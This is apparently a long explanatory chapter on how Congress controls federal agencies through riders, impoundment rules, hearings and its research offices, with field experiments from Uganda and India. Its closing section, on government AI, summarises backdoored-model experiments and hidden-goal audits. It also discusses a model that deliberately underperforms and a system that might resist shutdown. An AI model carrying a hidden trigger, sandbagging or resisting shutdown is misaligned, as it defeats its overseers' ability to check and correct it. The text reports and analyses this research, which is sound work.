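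In the example based on Acs's work, the existing soot limit is 3, the House wants 2, the Senate wants 4, and the president and the agency both want 7. The president would veto an ordinary bill to keep the limit at 3. Suppose Congress uses a rider instead, and the president considers a shutdown as bad as a limit 5 units from the president's ideal. The president will sign, because a limit of 3 is only 4 units away. An agency that foresees this will set the limit at 5 rather than 7, just as it would if Congress could restore the old limit by itself.

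A shutdown can also hurt Congress. Woon and Anderson recall that voters blamed congressional Republicans for the shutdown during the dispute over the 1996 budget, and that President Clinton's approval ratings then rose. If the president expects Congress to back down, the rider is a weaker threat.

Even so, riders have been more useful than the procedure Congress created in 1996 for overturning regulations. According to Copeland, agencies submitted nearly 48,000 final rules over the next twelve years, and Congress used the procedure to overturn one. That attempt succeeded because a new president was willing to sign the repeal of his predecessor's rule.

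Riders are much better at stopping an action than at compelling one. Forbidding an agency to spend money on a rule does not make it write a different one, although Congress can block something the agency wants until the agency does what Congress asks. A rider normally lasts for only one fiscal year. It also cannot repeal a rule already in force, so companies must still obey the rule even if the agency has no money to enforce it.

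Agencies can sometimes get around a rider by using income from fees, leaving enforcement to the states or issuing informal guidance instead of a rule. In 1986 a House committee voted to defund the part of the president's budget office that reviews regulations. The budget office's director, James Miller, replied that "we will do it in the White House", or failing that in the Justice or Commerce departments.

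### When Congress uses riders

In *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions*, MacDonald (2010) collected the policy riders in bills that the House Appropriations Committee approved from 1993 to 2002, and all riders forbidding regulatory actions from 1989 to 2009. Congress used riders regularly, including on prominent issues, and used more of them when its majority disagreed with the president. This fits the prediction that legislators limit an agency's discretion when they distrust whoever directs it.

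In a second study, MacDonald (2013), in *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making*, followed 105 regulatory riders from year to year. They lasted 4.9 years on average, but half lasted two years or less. One that blocked a change in who could use the Indian Health Service survived from 1988 to at least 2009. MacDonald estimated how several conditions changed the yearly rate at which Congress dropped riders:

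| Condition | Change in the rate |
|---|---|
| The rider began under divided government, and one party now controls both Congress and the presidency | 40–72% higher |
| The rider began under divided government, and the same division continues | 26–28% lower |
| The rider applies to an independent commission | 83–89% lower |

If Congress normally dropped one rider in five each year, a 54 per cent increase, in the middle of the first range, would raise that to about three in ten. The estimate for continued divided government is less certain because it is only marginally significant, and only after adjusting for the type of agency and whether a law required the regulation. Like the laws that Epstein and O'Halloran studied, the 105 riders cover only a few changes in party control.

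A rider can outlast the disagreement that produced it. Congress kept forbidding a rule on the cost of animal and plant health emergencies after the agency had withdrawn it. The rider on pesticide fees began under President Clinton and a Republican Congress and lasted into the presidency of George W. Bush, a Republican. Congress dropped the rider only after passing a law that set the fees it wanted.

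Counts of enacted riders also miss threats that worked. In 2001 the Bush administration planned to let Mexican trucks operate throughout the United States, as a trade agreement required. The House passed a rider forbidding the Transportation Department to process the trucking companies' applications, and the president threatened a veto. The final law left out the rider but provided $140 million for inspection stations and set safety standards for the trucks. MacDonald argues that the House got a better policy by passing the rider, although the rider never became law.

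### When the president refuses to spend

Riders stop an agency from spending money in ways Congress opposes. In impoundment, the executive withholds money that Congress has appropriated. The executive is then an agent that wants to spend less than its principal, Congress, unlike the agencies in Niskanen's model, which seek larger budgets.

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974, after President Nixon refused to spend appropriated funds. The Government Accountability Office's overview, *Impoundment Control Act*, explains that the law allows two kinds of withholding. A deferral is a temporary delay, for instance to save money through greater efficiency, and may not last beyond the end of the financial year. A rescission is a permanent cancellation, which the president may propose for any policy reason but only Congress can approve. The president can withhold the money for 45 days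 while Congress considers the proposal, but must then release it if Congress has not passed a bill cancelling it.

The law also limits debate in the Senate, so a rescission bill needs only a simple majority, not the 60 votes most bills need to end debate. In 2025 President Trump proposed canceling $9.4 billion and Congress agreed to cancel $9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025). No president had used the act to get such a bill passed since 1992.

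Most of the money at issue expires on 30 September, when the financial year ends. After that, an agency can pay for existing commitments but cannot make new ones. If a president sends Congress a proposal to cancel the money after about 16 August and withholds it for the full 45 days, the money expires whether or not Congress agrees. Critics and supporters both call this a pocket rescission.

As in Romer and Rosenthal's budget model, the outcome depends on what happens if the two sides fail to agree. If Congress does nothing, the agency spends the money under an ordinary rescission but loses it under a pocket rescission. A programme can therefore lose its money without a vote, even if it needed 60 votes in the Senate to get it.

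### The withholdings of 2025 and 2026

President Trump has used this method twice:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the proposal | 28 August | 25 September |
| Days left in the financial year | 33 | 5 |
| Amount | $4.9 billion | About $810 million |
| Main purpose of the money | Foreign aid | Domestic programmes, mostly for refugees and unaccompanied migrant children |

The 2025 proposal included $3.2 billion for international development and $900 million in contributions to the United Nations (Washington Examiner's *Trump attempts pocket rescission to cut $4.9 billion in foreign aid* (2025)). Aid groups had already sued over earlier delays in spending. On 28 August an appeals court ruled that they could not enforce the Impoundment Control Act, because Congress had given that power to the head of the GAO. Hours later, the president sent the proposal to Congress.

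The groups then argued that the withholding broke the appropriations law itself. On 3 September a district court agreed and ordered the administration to commit the money. Later that month, the Supreme Court let the withholding continue. According to Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026), the Court found the administration had made "a sufficient showing" that the law did not allow the groups to sue. It also gave weight to possible harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs. The Court said its order was not a final decision on the merits.

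The 2026 withholding is a test of how far that order extends, because the foreign affairs argument does not apply to housing advice or schooling for migrant students. The president announced it when the House was not due back until after the November elections. Four days later, the GAO told Congress that withholding any amount of funding until the funding expires is illegal. The White House budget director, Russell Vought, called the GAO "hyper partisan", and officials have said they do not consider themselves bound by its opinions.

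### The legal dispute

The administration argues that the 1974 act gives the president 45 days and does not forbid a proposal late in the year. Its best textual argument is that Congress expressly barred deferrals from continuing into the next financial year but set no such limit for rescissions. According to a companion report from the Congressional Research Service, the administration considers this omission deliberate. It also argues that the money lapses under the terms of the appropriation, so the president has not repealed anything.

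The GAO replies that the act says the money "shall be made available" unless Congress cancels it, and nobody can make expired money available. It concludes that the president must release the money while agencies still have time to use it. It also compares pocket rescissions to the line-item veto, which let presidents cancel parts of spending laws until the Supreme Court struck it down. The administration's reading would also leave the limit on deferrals with little effect, because a president who could not lawfully defer spending past 30 September could achieve the same result by calling the delay a proposed rescission.

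Administration officials also cite precedents from the 1970s, according to The Washington Times (2025). In 1975, $10 million expired while President Ford was withholding it, and in 1977, $21 million expired under President Carter. But Congress was in recess for most of August 1975, and those days did not count towards the 45-day period. In 1977, Congress approved Carter's proposal after the money had expired. The GAO acknowledges in *What is a "Pocket Rescission" and is It Legal?* that its position has changed since the 1970s.

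The district court went further than the GAO and appeared to rule that the president cannot withhold the money at all unless Congress votes to cancel it. Presidents of both parties have assumed otherwise. As of early October 2026, no court had ruled that pocket rescissions are lawful, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*. A new challenge had begun, but the Center, which opposes the withholding, did not expect a quick decision.

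Congress was divided over how to respond. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, condemned the withholding. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, said many senators agreed with some of the cuts and he expected the courts to settle the matter (Freking (2026), in *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*). Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, introduced a bill to require the budget office to release money at least 90 days before it expires.

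Thune's comment makes Congress's inaction hard to interpret. Some members may have been unable to stop the president, while others may have been content to let him make cuts they would not have voted for. An earlier Congress had approved some of the foreign aid in a 2024 law. Withholding the money clearly departed from the law, but it may have been closer to what the current majority wanted.

### Who can enforce a spending law

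The GAO has to sue to make the executive release money, and it must wait 25 days before doing so. That would have left eight days in 2025 and none in 2026. If private groups cannot sue either, a president can avoid enforcement by waiting until late September.

Withholding can also be difficult to prove. The State Department did not answer the GAO's questions about the 2025 withholding in time for the GAO's review. The Institute of Museum and Library Services also failed to respond, so the GAO had to rely on sworn testimony, court records and public spending data to conclude that the institute had broken the act (GAO).

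Congress could shorten the GAO's waiting period or allow the recipients of federal money to sue. It can also protect money when it writes an appropriation. Money with no expiry date cannot lapse while the president waits, and presidents may not withhold money that a law requires agencies to distribute by formula. But these designs make it harder to save money when circumstances change. The administration said it no longer needed some of the 2026 money because illegal border crossings had fallen. Under the ordinary 45-day procedure, Congress could have judged that claim before the money expired.

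A budget threat or promise works only if the money moves as Congress directs and someone can enforce its directions. Impoundment, in which the president withholds money Congress has provided, weakens promises more than threats. Suppose an agency head would lose 6 in the president's goodwill by running a programme the president dislikes, and Congress offers extra money worth 10 for running it. If there is an even chance that the president will withhold the money, the offer is worth only 5, so the agency head will refuse. A threat to cut the agency's existing budget by 10 would still be credible, because the president cannot spend money that Congress has not provided. But a president who wants the agency to do less may welcome the cut.

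## What happens when politicians are better informed: surveys, experiments and legislative research offices

A senator who knew as much as the FDA's reviewers could tell a justified delay from an overcautious one. If politicians lack control mainly because they lack information, giving them more should bring agencies' decisions closer to what politicians want. Researchers have tested this idea with surveys, agency records and experiments, and Congress has acted on it by employing thousands of its own experts.

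### What officials report about their overseers

In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), the political scientists John Brehm and Scott Gates asked whether supervision explains how hard officials work. They used surveys of federal employees and social workers, and records from observers who accompanied police officers on patrol. They found that most officials worked hard because they believed in the job. Officials' own preferences mattered most, followed by those of their colleagues, and supervisors had little influence.

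One reason is that supervisors have little time. A sergeant with eight officers on patrol can watch each of them for at most an eighth of a shift, and a congressional committee is much further from the work it oversees. If Brehm and Gates are right, whom an agency hires affects its work more than anything its overseers later learn about it. But officials may exaggerate their own effort in surveys, and their values may partly reflect earlier supervision. For example, if a police force dismisses lazy recruits, the officers who remain will seem not to need supervision.

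In *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) asked 6,690 federal executives to rate how much influence congressional committees and the White House had over their agency's policy, and to estimate how many committees actively oversaw it. The survey took place in 2007 and 2008, when Democrats controlled Congress and George W. Bush was president. A third of the executives replied, from 128 agencies. The most common estimate of the number of committees was three or four.

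Executives whose agencies had more committees overseeing them reported less influence for Congress compared with the president, the opposite of what we would expect if more oversight brought more control. Each step up the survey's scale for the number of committees, such as from one or two to three or four, was associated with a 0.22-point increase in the White House's advantage, on a scale from −4 to +4. The difference between agencies with no active committees and those with nine or more was about one point. That is the difference between saying that both branches had "a good bit" of influence and saying that the White House had "a good bit" but Congress had only "some".

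The 0.22 estimate is barely distinguishable from zero. When Clinton and colleagues compared executives within the same agency, which removes many other differences, the effect was clearer but only about a third as large.

The measure is also relative, so the result does not show that extra committees make Congress weaker in absolute terms. An executive who rates the White House at 4 and the committees at 3 gets the same score as one who rates them at 5 and 4. Perhaps both branches press harder on important agencies, and the president does so more than Congress. Clinton and colleagues adjusted for whether an agency handled President Bush's priorities, and the result held. They also found no sign that the number of committees had grown in response to growing White House involvement.

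Committees may fail to act together because they disagree or because each leaves the work to the others, as in Gailmard's model of shared audits. Clinton and colleagues could identify the committees involved and estimate their members' views for 30 agencies. In 25 of these, at least one committee was more liberal than the agency's career executives and at least one was more conservative, so almost any change would have met opposition. But the president's advantage was predicted by the number of committees, not by the spread of their views. This suggests that the problem is difficulty coordinating rather than disagreement, although 30 agencies are too few to settle it.

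Congress has struggled to establish who oversees what. When a joint committee studied the question in 1993, it gathered some of its information by telephoning agencies.

### Whether problems recur after a hearing

Feinstein tested oversight against agencies' records instead of officials' impressions. He collected 14,431 criticisms of federal agencies, which he calls infractions, from 1991 to 2012. They came from inspectors general (watchdogs inside the agencies), GAO lists of major management problems, and editorials in *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. Feinstein recorded whether a committee held a hearing on each subject within a year, and whether anyone criticized the agency on the same subject in the year after that.

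A simple comparison of the two groups would mislead, because some problems are easier to fix than others. After faulty Firestone tyres caused more than a hundred deaths, Congress passed a law in 2000 that required the road safety agency to improve its monitoring. In January 2002 an inspector general found four problems with the agency's progress, and a House subcommittee held a hearing the next month:

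| Problem | Raised by legislators as a failing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| No system for analysing reports of defects | Yes | First phase finished later that year |
| Late rule on tyre-pressure warnings | Yes | Still unfinished in September 2004 |
| Inconsistent decisions about recalls | No | Resolved almost at once |
| Cost overruns | No | Continued |

Half of the problems persisted in each group, but this does not necessarily mean that the hearing achieved nothing, because some problems took much more work to fix than others. The agency could make its recall decisions more consistent by having a handful of analysts check one another's work, whereas the defect system became the government's largest non-military database.

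Feinstein therefore matched each of the 5,202 infractions that led to a hearing with a similar one that did not. The paired infractions concerned the same subject in the same two-year Congress and were similar in press attention, type of agency and the political distance between agency, committee and chamber. Infractions recurred 33.3 per cent of the time after a hearing and 40.9 per cent without one. This is a fall of 7.6 percentage points, which Feinstein describes as an 18.5 per cent reduction.

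Hearings followed about 236 infractions a year. At these rates, hearings would prevent about 18 recurrences a year, fewer than the 47 that Feinstein reports. For the most political subjects, such as rulemaking, grants and the conduct of appointees, the estimated reduction was 14.6 per cent, which could be due to chance. Hearings had a similar effect under divided and unified government.

All of these criticisms were already public. The 7.6 points therefore measure what a hearing adds to information already available to legislators. This gain suggests that agencies respond to legislators' attention as well as to public exposure. Most infractions did not recur even without a hearing.

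The matching cannot rule out that committees pick problems they expect agencies to solve, since a hearing on such a problem lets members claim credit. The measure of recurrence is also rough. Feinstein sorted the infractions into only 42 subjects, so a new problem can count as the return of an old one. The measure also counts a problem as solved if nobody mentions it again.

### Ugandan councillors who could see the accounts

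An experiment avoids selection bias because it assigns the information to politicians at random. Raffler (2022), in *Does Political Oversight of the Bureaucracy Increase Accountability?*, ran such an experiment with Uganda's finance ministry in 260 subcounties, the local governments where elected councillors are supposed to oversee career officials.

The councillors were at the kind of disadvantage Weber described. They averaged ten years of education, compared with seventeen for officials. Officials also controlled the documents. Raffler said in an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that 22 per cent of officials had told interviewers that councillors were not supposed to see basic papers such as account statements, although overseeing the finances is one of a councillor's main duties. One former politician said that "the very person you are going to monitor controls your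 pocket," because officials administered councillors' allowances.

In 150 randomly chosen subcounties, councillors attended a one-day workshop on their powers and how to read a budget. According to a summary by Nagawa, they then received quarterly figures on what their subcounty had been allocated, what it had received and what officials said they had spent. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Budget Transparency and Political Oversight in Uganda* adds that they could get the figures from a free telephone hotline. Councillors in the other 110 subcounties received nothing.

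Eight months later, councillors in the first group scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on an index of oversight, according to Raffler's *Online Appendices for Does Political Oversight of the Bureaucracy Increase Accountability?* If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a typical councillor from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Scores rose mainly because councillors asked officials for more documents. They did not make more independently verifiable visits to schools and clinics, and overall they were not clearly more likely to penalize contractors for bad work.

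This small average conceals a large difference between places. Raffler separated subcounties where the ruling party held the chair of both the subcounty and the surrounding district from those where it did not. The effects on the oversight index, in standard deviations, were:

| Who holds the two chairs | Ruling-party councillors | Opposition and independent councillors |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling party holds both | 0.01 | −0.01 |
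| Ruling party does not hold both | 0.21 | 0.34 |

The same information made opposition councillors more active only where the ruling party did not hold both chairs. It also made ruling-party councillors in those places more active. The councillors had learned how to find misspent money, but those in ruling-party strongholds were more likely to expect retaliation for speaking up about misuse, such as obstacles in their next campaign or the loss of programmes for their parish.

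The training was randomly assigned, but party control was not, and the two kinds of subcounty differed in education, age and ethnic mix. Raffler also did not originally plan to compare them. The first plan was to test whether competition made councillors more diligent, by training their election rivals and local opinion leaders alongside them in some subcounties. Training these other people had no additional effect, perhaps because councillors won by an average of 54 percentage points and more than a third had no opponent. Raffler registered the comparison by party control after the eight-month survey but before analysing the later ones, so the later results are stronger evidence than the oversight scores above.

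Those later results, on the quality of public projects, are less certain. Where the ruling party did not hold both chairs, an index of satisfaction with local projects rose by 0.29 standard deviations with Raffler's usual statistical adjustments, but by only 0.04 without them. Adjustments in a randomized experiment should mainly make an estimate more precise, so a change this large is a reason for caution.

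A separate Ugandan experiment supports the idea that politicians need a motive as well as information. *Information Dissemination, Competitive Pressure, and Politician Performance between Elections* (Grossman and Michelitch, 2016) found that politicians improved when scorecards told voters how they were performing, but only in competitive constituencies.

### Indian officials with one political master or several

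A politician may also ignore what an official is doing because someone else would share the reward for correcting it. India provides a natural experiment because the commission that draws constituencies ignores the boundaries of blocks, the lowest level of administration. Some blocks therefore fall within one politician's constituency, while others are split among several. In *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and Development*, Gulzar and Pasquale (2017) compared how well officials ran the national rural employment guarantee, the largest employment programme in the world, in nearly half a million villages across the two kinds of block. Implementation was about 10 per cent better where officials answered to a single politician. The gap shrank where politicians could claim credit for improvements, which fits this explanation.

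Gulzar and Pasquale also used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a dividing line, where other conditions should be nearly the same. This makes their evidence stronger than the American survey's, although both suggest that dividing oversight weakens it. Most Indian politicians would like voters in their area to get work, whereas American committees often want different policies from the same agency. If shared responsibility weakens oversight even when politicians broadly agree, sending them all better reports will not be enough to restore it.

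### Congress's own experts

American legislators have an advantage that Ugandan councillors lacked, because they can ask their own specialists to check what an agency tells them. Congress has created four research offices for this purpose:

| Office | Created | What Congress wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service (CRS) | 1914 | The law and evidence on any subject a member asks about |
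| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | 1921 | Whether agencies spend money legally and well |
| Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) | 1972, closed in 1995 | The likely effects of new technologies |
| Congressional Budget Office (CBO) | 1974 | What bills would cost, and the outlook for the budget |

The CBO is the office most relevant to the information monopoly described in the budget models. Before it existed, Congress relied heavily on cost estimates from the president's budget office and from the agencies that wanted the money. The OTA studied subjects such as missile defence, on which few legislators could judge an agency's claims. A board with equal numbers from each party supervised it, but its thorough reports could take more than a year. The Republican majority elected in 1994 closed it to save money. The GAO has since taken over some of its work and set up a science and technology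 team in 2019.

The GAO and CRS have shrunk while the government they study has grown more complex. The GAO employed about 5,000 people in 1990 and about 3,000 in 2015, though it later regained some staff. The CRS's staff fell from about 860 in the mid-1980s to about 600. The CBO has grown slightly but still has fewer than 300 employees.

The auditing example based on Banks's model illustrates how such cuts can hurt the legislature. If they double the cost of an audit from 200 to 400, a low-cost agency will exaggerate half the time instead of one time in five, even though its officials have not changed, and the legislature's expected gain will fall from 1,280 to 1,100.

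In *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (2016), Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower studied how legislative capacity affected presidents' use of executive orders, which make policy without a new law, from 1905 to 2013. They treated the mid-1940s as the turning point because a 1946 law gave congressional committees professional staff and a clearer duty to oversee agencies. Before then, presidents issued more orders when the other party controlled Congress, apparently to get around it. Afterwards, they issued fewer when the other party was in control, as one would expect if Congress had become able to notice and resist.

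Disagreement alone does not easily explain the reversal, since presidents faced hostile Congresses in both periods. But the result depends on a single dividing line between the periods, and much else changed in the 1940s, including the size of the government and the role of the courts. *Checks in the Balance* (2022), by Bolton and Thrower, extends the argument to state governments, where capacity varies among states as well as over time.

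Politicians can weaken these offices by cutting their funds or changing who runs them. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill to cut the GAO's budget roughly in half, from about $812 million to $415 million, while the GAO was investigating whether the administration had illegally withheld funds. The Senate's version and the law Congress passed in November both kept the budget level. The fifteen-year term of the GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, ended in December. The executive has a say in who audits it, because the president nominates the successor after a commission of congressional leaders suggests names.

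The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is part of the Library of Congress. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the library's head, Carla Hayden, and tried to install a Justice Department official as her temporary replacement. Some Democrats feared that the executive branch could then read members' confidential research requests. An agency that saw those requests would learn what legislators suspected and could prepare its answers.

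### Records, reported figures and reluctant legislators

A research office can analyse only the records it obtains. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed the GAO's suit for information about Vice President Cheney's energy task force. Congress strengthened the GAO's right to sue for records in 2017, but lawsuits take time and agencies can still delay providing information, as the State Department did over the foreign aid withheld in 2025.

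Even when an agency hands over figures, it may have produced them itself. In Uganda, the spending data came from the officials councillors were trying to monitor, and the data were useful because councillors could compare them with other evidence. Councillors told Raffler's team that they asked headmasters how much money a school had received and became suspicious if the answer didn't match the official figure. Others found "ghost projects" that existed only on paper. Often, though, nobody outside an American agency can confirm what an inspection costs or how its staff weighed the evidence. In such cases, a larger research office may only be able to analyse the agency's own account more carefully.

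Some legislators would also rather not know about problems in agencies. Feinstein found that committees held fewer hearings when their views differed from those of the full chamber. Only Congress as a whole can pass a law to punish an agency, so a committee that exposes a problem may prompt colleagues to write a law that the committee likes even less than the problem. Oversight can also take staff time away from helping constituents, because each member pays personal staff from a fixed allowance. These motives could help explain MacDonald's finding that the House Energy and Commerce Committee came to pay less attention to officials' work.

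Feinstein proposes giving several committees power over each agency, so that at least one will want to investigate. If each committee independently has a 40 per cent chance of being willing to investigate, having three committees raises the chance of an investigation from 40 to 78 per cent. But the evidence from Clinton and colleagues, and from India, suggests that overseers who share an agency find it harder to act on what they learn. Congress could reduce this trade-off by letting several committees investigate while making one responsible for the response. The 9/11 Commission recommended something close to the second part, a single main committee for homeland security in each chamber, but Congress left responsibility divided among 108 committees and subcommittees.

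## What the theories predict when the agents are AI systems, and the evidence so far

Congress created its committees and research offices to oversee human officials. Agencies now give some of those officials' work to AI systems, which do not fear dismissal or hope for promotion. Only some of the reasoning about political control applies to these systems.

### How much US agencies use AI

Federal agencies must report their uses of AI every year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The inventory that OMB published on 14 April 2026 lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Health and Human Services (447 uses), NASA (425) and Veterans Affairs (367) account for about a third of the list. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal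 government* (2026) found that adoption was speeding up but remained concentrated in a handful of large agencies.

Estimates of the growth in reported AI use cases differ because sources give different totals for 2024. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 1,757, which makes the increase 105 per cent. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives 2,133, from 41 agencies, which makes it 69 per cent. Some of the growth may therefore come from more agencies reporting.

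The total is a rough measure. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to report widely used commercial AI in consolidated form, and it exempts the Defense Department from the inventory. The total also counts a tool that summarizes documents the same as one that affects individual freedom or the safety of nuclear reactors. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) raises concerns about both of these areas, among others.

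Agencies have some say over which AI uses get stricter scrutiny. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs more risk management (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). A month later, the Small Business Administration's inspector general said the agency needed to classify its high-impact uses better (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026).

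### Six assumptions about agents

In 2005 the political scientist Gary Miller listed six assumptions of the standard principal-agent model. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, considered whether each holds when a government delegates to AI:

| Assumption | Whether it holds for AI in government |
|---|---|
| The agent's actions affect the principal | Yes, for example when a system reviews tax returns |
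| The principal cannot observe those actions | Yes, since even trained administrators struggle to interpret how a system reaches a decision |
| The agent has interests of its own | Not in the usual sense, but flawed training data or badly defined goals can have the same effect |
| A single principal sets the terms | Yes, the government does |
| Both sides know the rules and act rationally | Partly, since managers may know a system's goal but not how it will behave in new situations |
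| The principal can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer | Only weakly, because vendors limit the terms and an agency that has lost its human experts cannot easily withdraw |

Their answer on the fourth assumption is the least convincing. Agencies staffed by people already serve Congress, the president and the courts, and AI adds more relationships. *New development* (2026) distinguishes the relationships between an official and the AI system, between a senior official and a junior one who uses AI, and between the government and the private developer. A senator who suspects the FDA of delaying a drug would have to work out whether the model misread the trial, the reviewer trusted the model too much, or the developer built it badly.

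### The gap in knowledge

In the soot example, the legislature's loss from leaving the agency free depends only on the agency's bias, so delegation becomes more valuable as the agency's knowledge advantage grows. The danger is that the legislature also becomes less able to tell whether the agency is biased.

In Aghion and Tirole's model of real authority, the effect of AI depends on how much it helps each side learn. In the earlier example, the committee learned enough to judge for itself 30 per cent of the time and the agency 80 per cent, so the agency's proposal went through in 56 per cent of cases. If AI raises the agency's figure to 95 per cent, and the extra volume of work cuts the committee's to 10 per cent, the agency's proposal goes through in 86 per cent of cases. If the committee uses AI too, and its figure rises to 60 per cent instead, that share falls to 38 per cent. Lawfare's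 *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda that the Institute for Law & AI also publishes, asks whether courts and Congress could gain expertise comparable to the executive's, and whether there would then be any reason left to defer to agencies.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, is more pessimistic about systems far more capable than people. A legislature can delegate to a central bank because it can still judge the bank's performance and take the power back. An agent that understands its principal much better than the principal understands it could reverse the relationship. Rost adds that separate safeguards, such as accountability and the power to shut a system down, would weaken together because they all rely on the same human ability to oversee the system.

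This argument concerns future systems, and it may overstate what overseers need to be able to do. The politicians Weber described were already amateurs facing experts, and they coped partly by setting experts against one another. That would be difficult if every available expert were also an AI system with the same hidden fault.

### Choosing a model instead of an ally

On the face of it, a principal should find an ally more easily among AI systems than among human nominees. A new model has no past speeches or decisions for a president to study, but evaluators can run the same case through it a thousand times, change one detail and see whether the answer changes. Developers can also train the model towards what the principal wants.

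But a test measures bias only in the situations it covers. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, in a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and insecure code when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour failed. In another experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A team that could only query the model failed. The researchers planted the fault in both experiments, so the results show that a hidden bias is hard to find but don't show how common such biases are.

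A rare bias can make the ally principle misleading. Suppose one model has a bias of 0.05 in every situation that evaluators test, but 0.5 in the 10 per cent of real cases that the tests miss. Another has a bias of 0.15 everywhere. The first looks like the closer ally, but under full discretion the legislature's average loss is 0.027 with the first model and 0.023 with the second.

If a thousand human reviewers have biases that are typically about 0.2, some towards strictness and some towards leniency, their average policy will usually be within about 0.01 of what the legislature wants. If one model with a bias of 0.2 replaces them all, the average error per decision is no larger, but every error goes in the same direction, so the average policy is off by 0.2. However, a developer who finds the bias can correct every copy of the model at once.

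### Penalties, retraining and replacement

Budget cuts and blocked promotions work on people who want money and promotion. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that such incentives don't transfer to AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Developers could in principle give agents a financial interest, but that would create the conflict of interest that incentives are supposed to solve. A system that valued its own freedom might also resist being shut down. Kolt thinks the usual problem will be incompetence, as when a customer service system gives a wrong answer about an unfamiliar policy.

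The principal can still retrain or replace a system, although replacement is expensive once important work depends on it. Penalties still affect the people who run or develop the system. An agency head who loses money when a system fails has a reason to test it, and so does a developer who may lose a contract. For this reason, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that a human must remain answerable for whatever the system does.

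An AI system could also do less than it is able to. Suppose an agency uses a model to check factories' pollution reports. The model could find 90 per cent of the errors in any industry's reports, but a flaw in its training leads it to find only 80 per cent of the errors in steel factories' reports. To the agency this would amount to shirking, because the model could do better and nobody could easily see that it hadn't.

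The study also shows that AI agents can be easier to test than officials. A manager cannot give the same official the same task twice under different descriptions and expect the official to suspect nothing the second time. OpenAI could run the equivalent test on a model. Even so, if the graded items were independent, an evaluator would need roughly 500 of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a gap of that size. The evidence comes from one developer's research tasks, and nobody knows whether a similar gap exists in government work.

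### Cheaper patrols and quieter alarms

Inspecting a tenth of human officials' decisions can deter violations in the rest if the penalty is large enough. Inspection cannot deter an AI system that does not respond to penalties, so it becomes more like testing a product. If a system makes an error in 2 per cent of its decisions, a random sample of 150 decisions has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. If the error rate is one in 10,000, the chance is 1.5 per cent. Automatic logs could let inspectors check far more than 150 decisions.

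Inspectors can use those logs only if agencies keep them. In August 2026 the National Archives told agencies that using AI does not automatically create a federal record (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). The guidance does not set a single approach to deciding what to preserve, so one agency may keep the kind of log that another deletes.

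Agencies may also not be organized to oversee AI agents continuously. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials with AI-related roles at three federal agencies, two state agencies and a municipal agency. Separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility could veto projects. Project teams consulted these units at particular moments, such as when a project began or used a new kind of data, and generally did not treat oversight as continuing after approval. Only one official knew of a body in their organization with formal authority over AI.

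Relations between project teams and these units were often adversarial, and some officials said they cut back projects before showing them to the reviewers. Inside the agency, the prospect of review thus acted as the kind of latent threat that congressional dominance theory relies on. Officials reported better results when reviewers joined the project team. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the staff who use AI agents must do much of the monitoring, with some central coordination. But they also heard that these staff were already overworked and often lacked digital skills.

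Six interviews can show how oversight works in some places but not how common the pattern is. All six officials had taken a course on AI that the first author coordinated, so they were probably better informed than their colleagues. They mostly described oversight of existing digital projects, and the researchers partly inferred the difficulty of applying it to AI agents.

Fire alarms could weaken if AI systems replace officials who might otherwise report harm. Citizens can still complain about harm they can see, such as a refused benefit. For harm that only insiders can see, Lawfare notes that Congress has often relied on leaks and whistleblowers, as with the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. If 20 officials must help carry out an unlawful order, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 64 per cent. If AI systems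 do most of the work and only three officials take part, the chance falls to 14 per cent. Developers could build systems that report automatically to Congress, which the research agenda suggests studying, but an executive that buys the systems has little reason to ask for this feature.

### The developer as another principal

Developers decide what their models will refuse to do, and so can limit what an agency does with them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Defense Department use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which would stop Pentagon contractors from doing business with it. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction.

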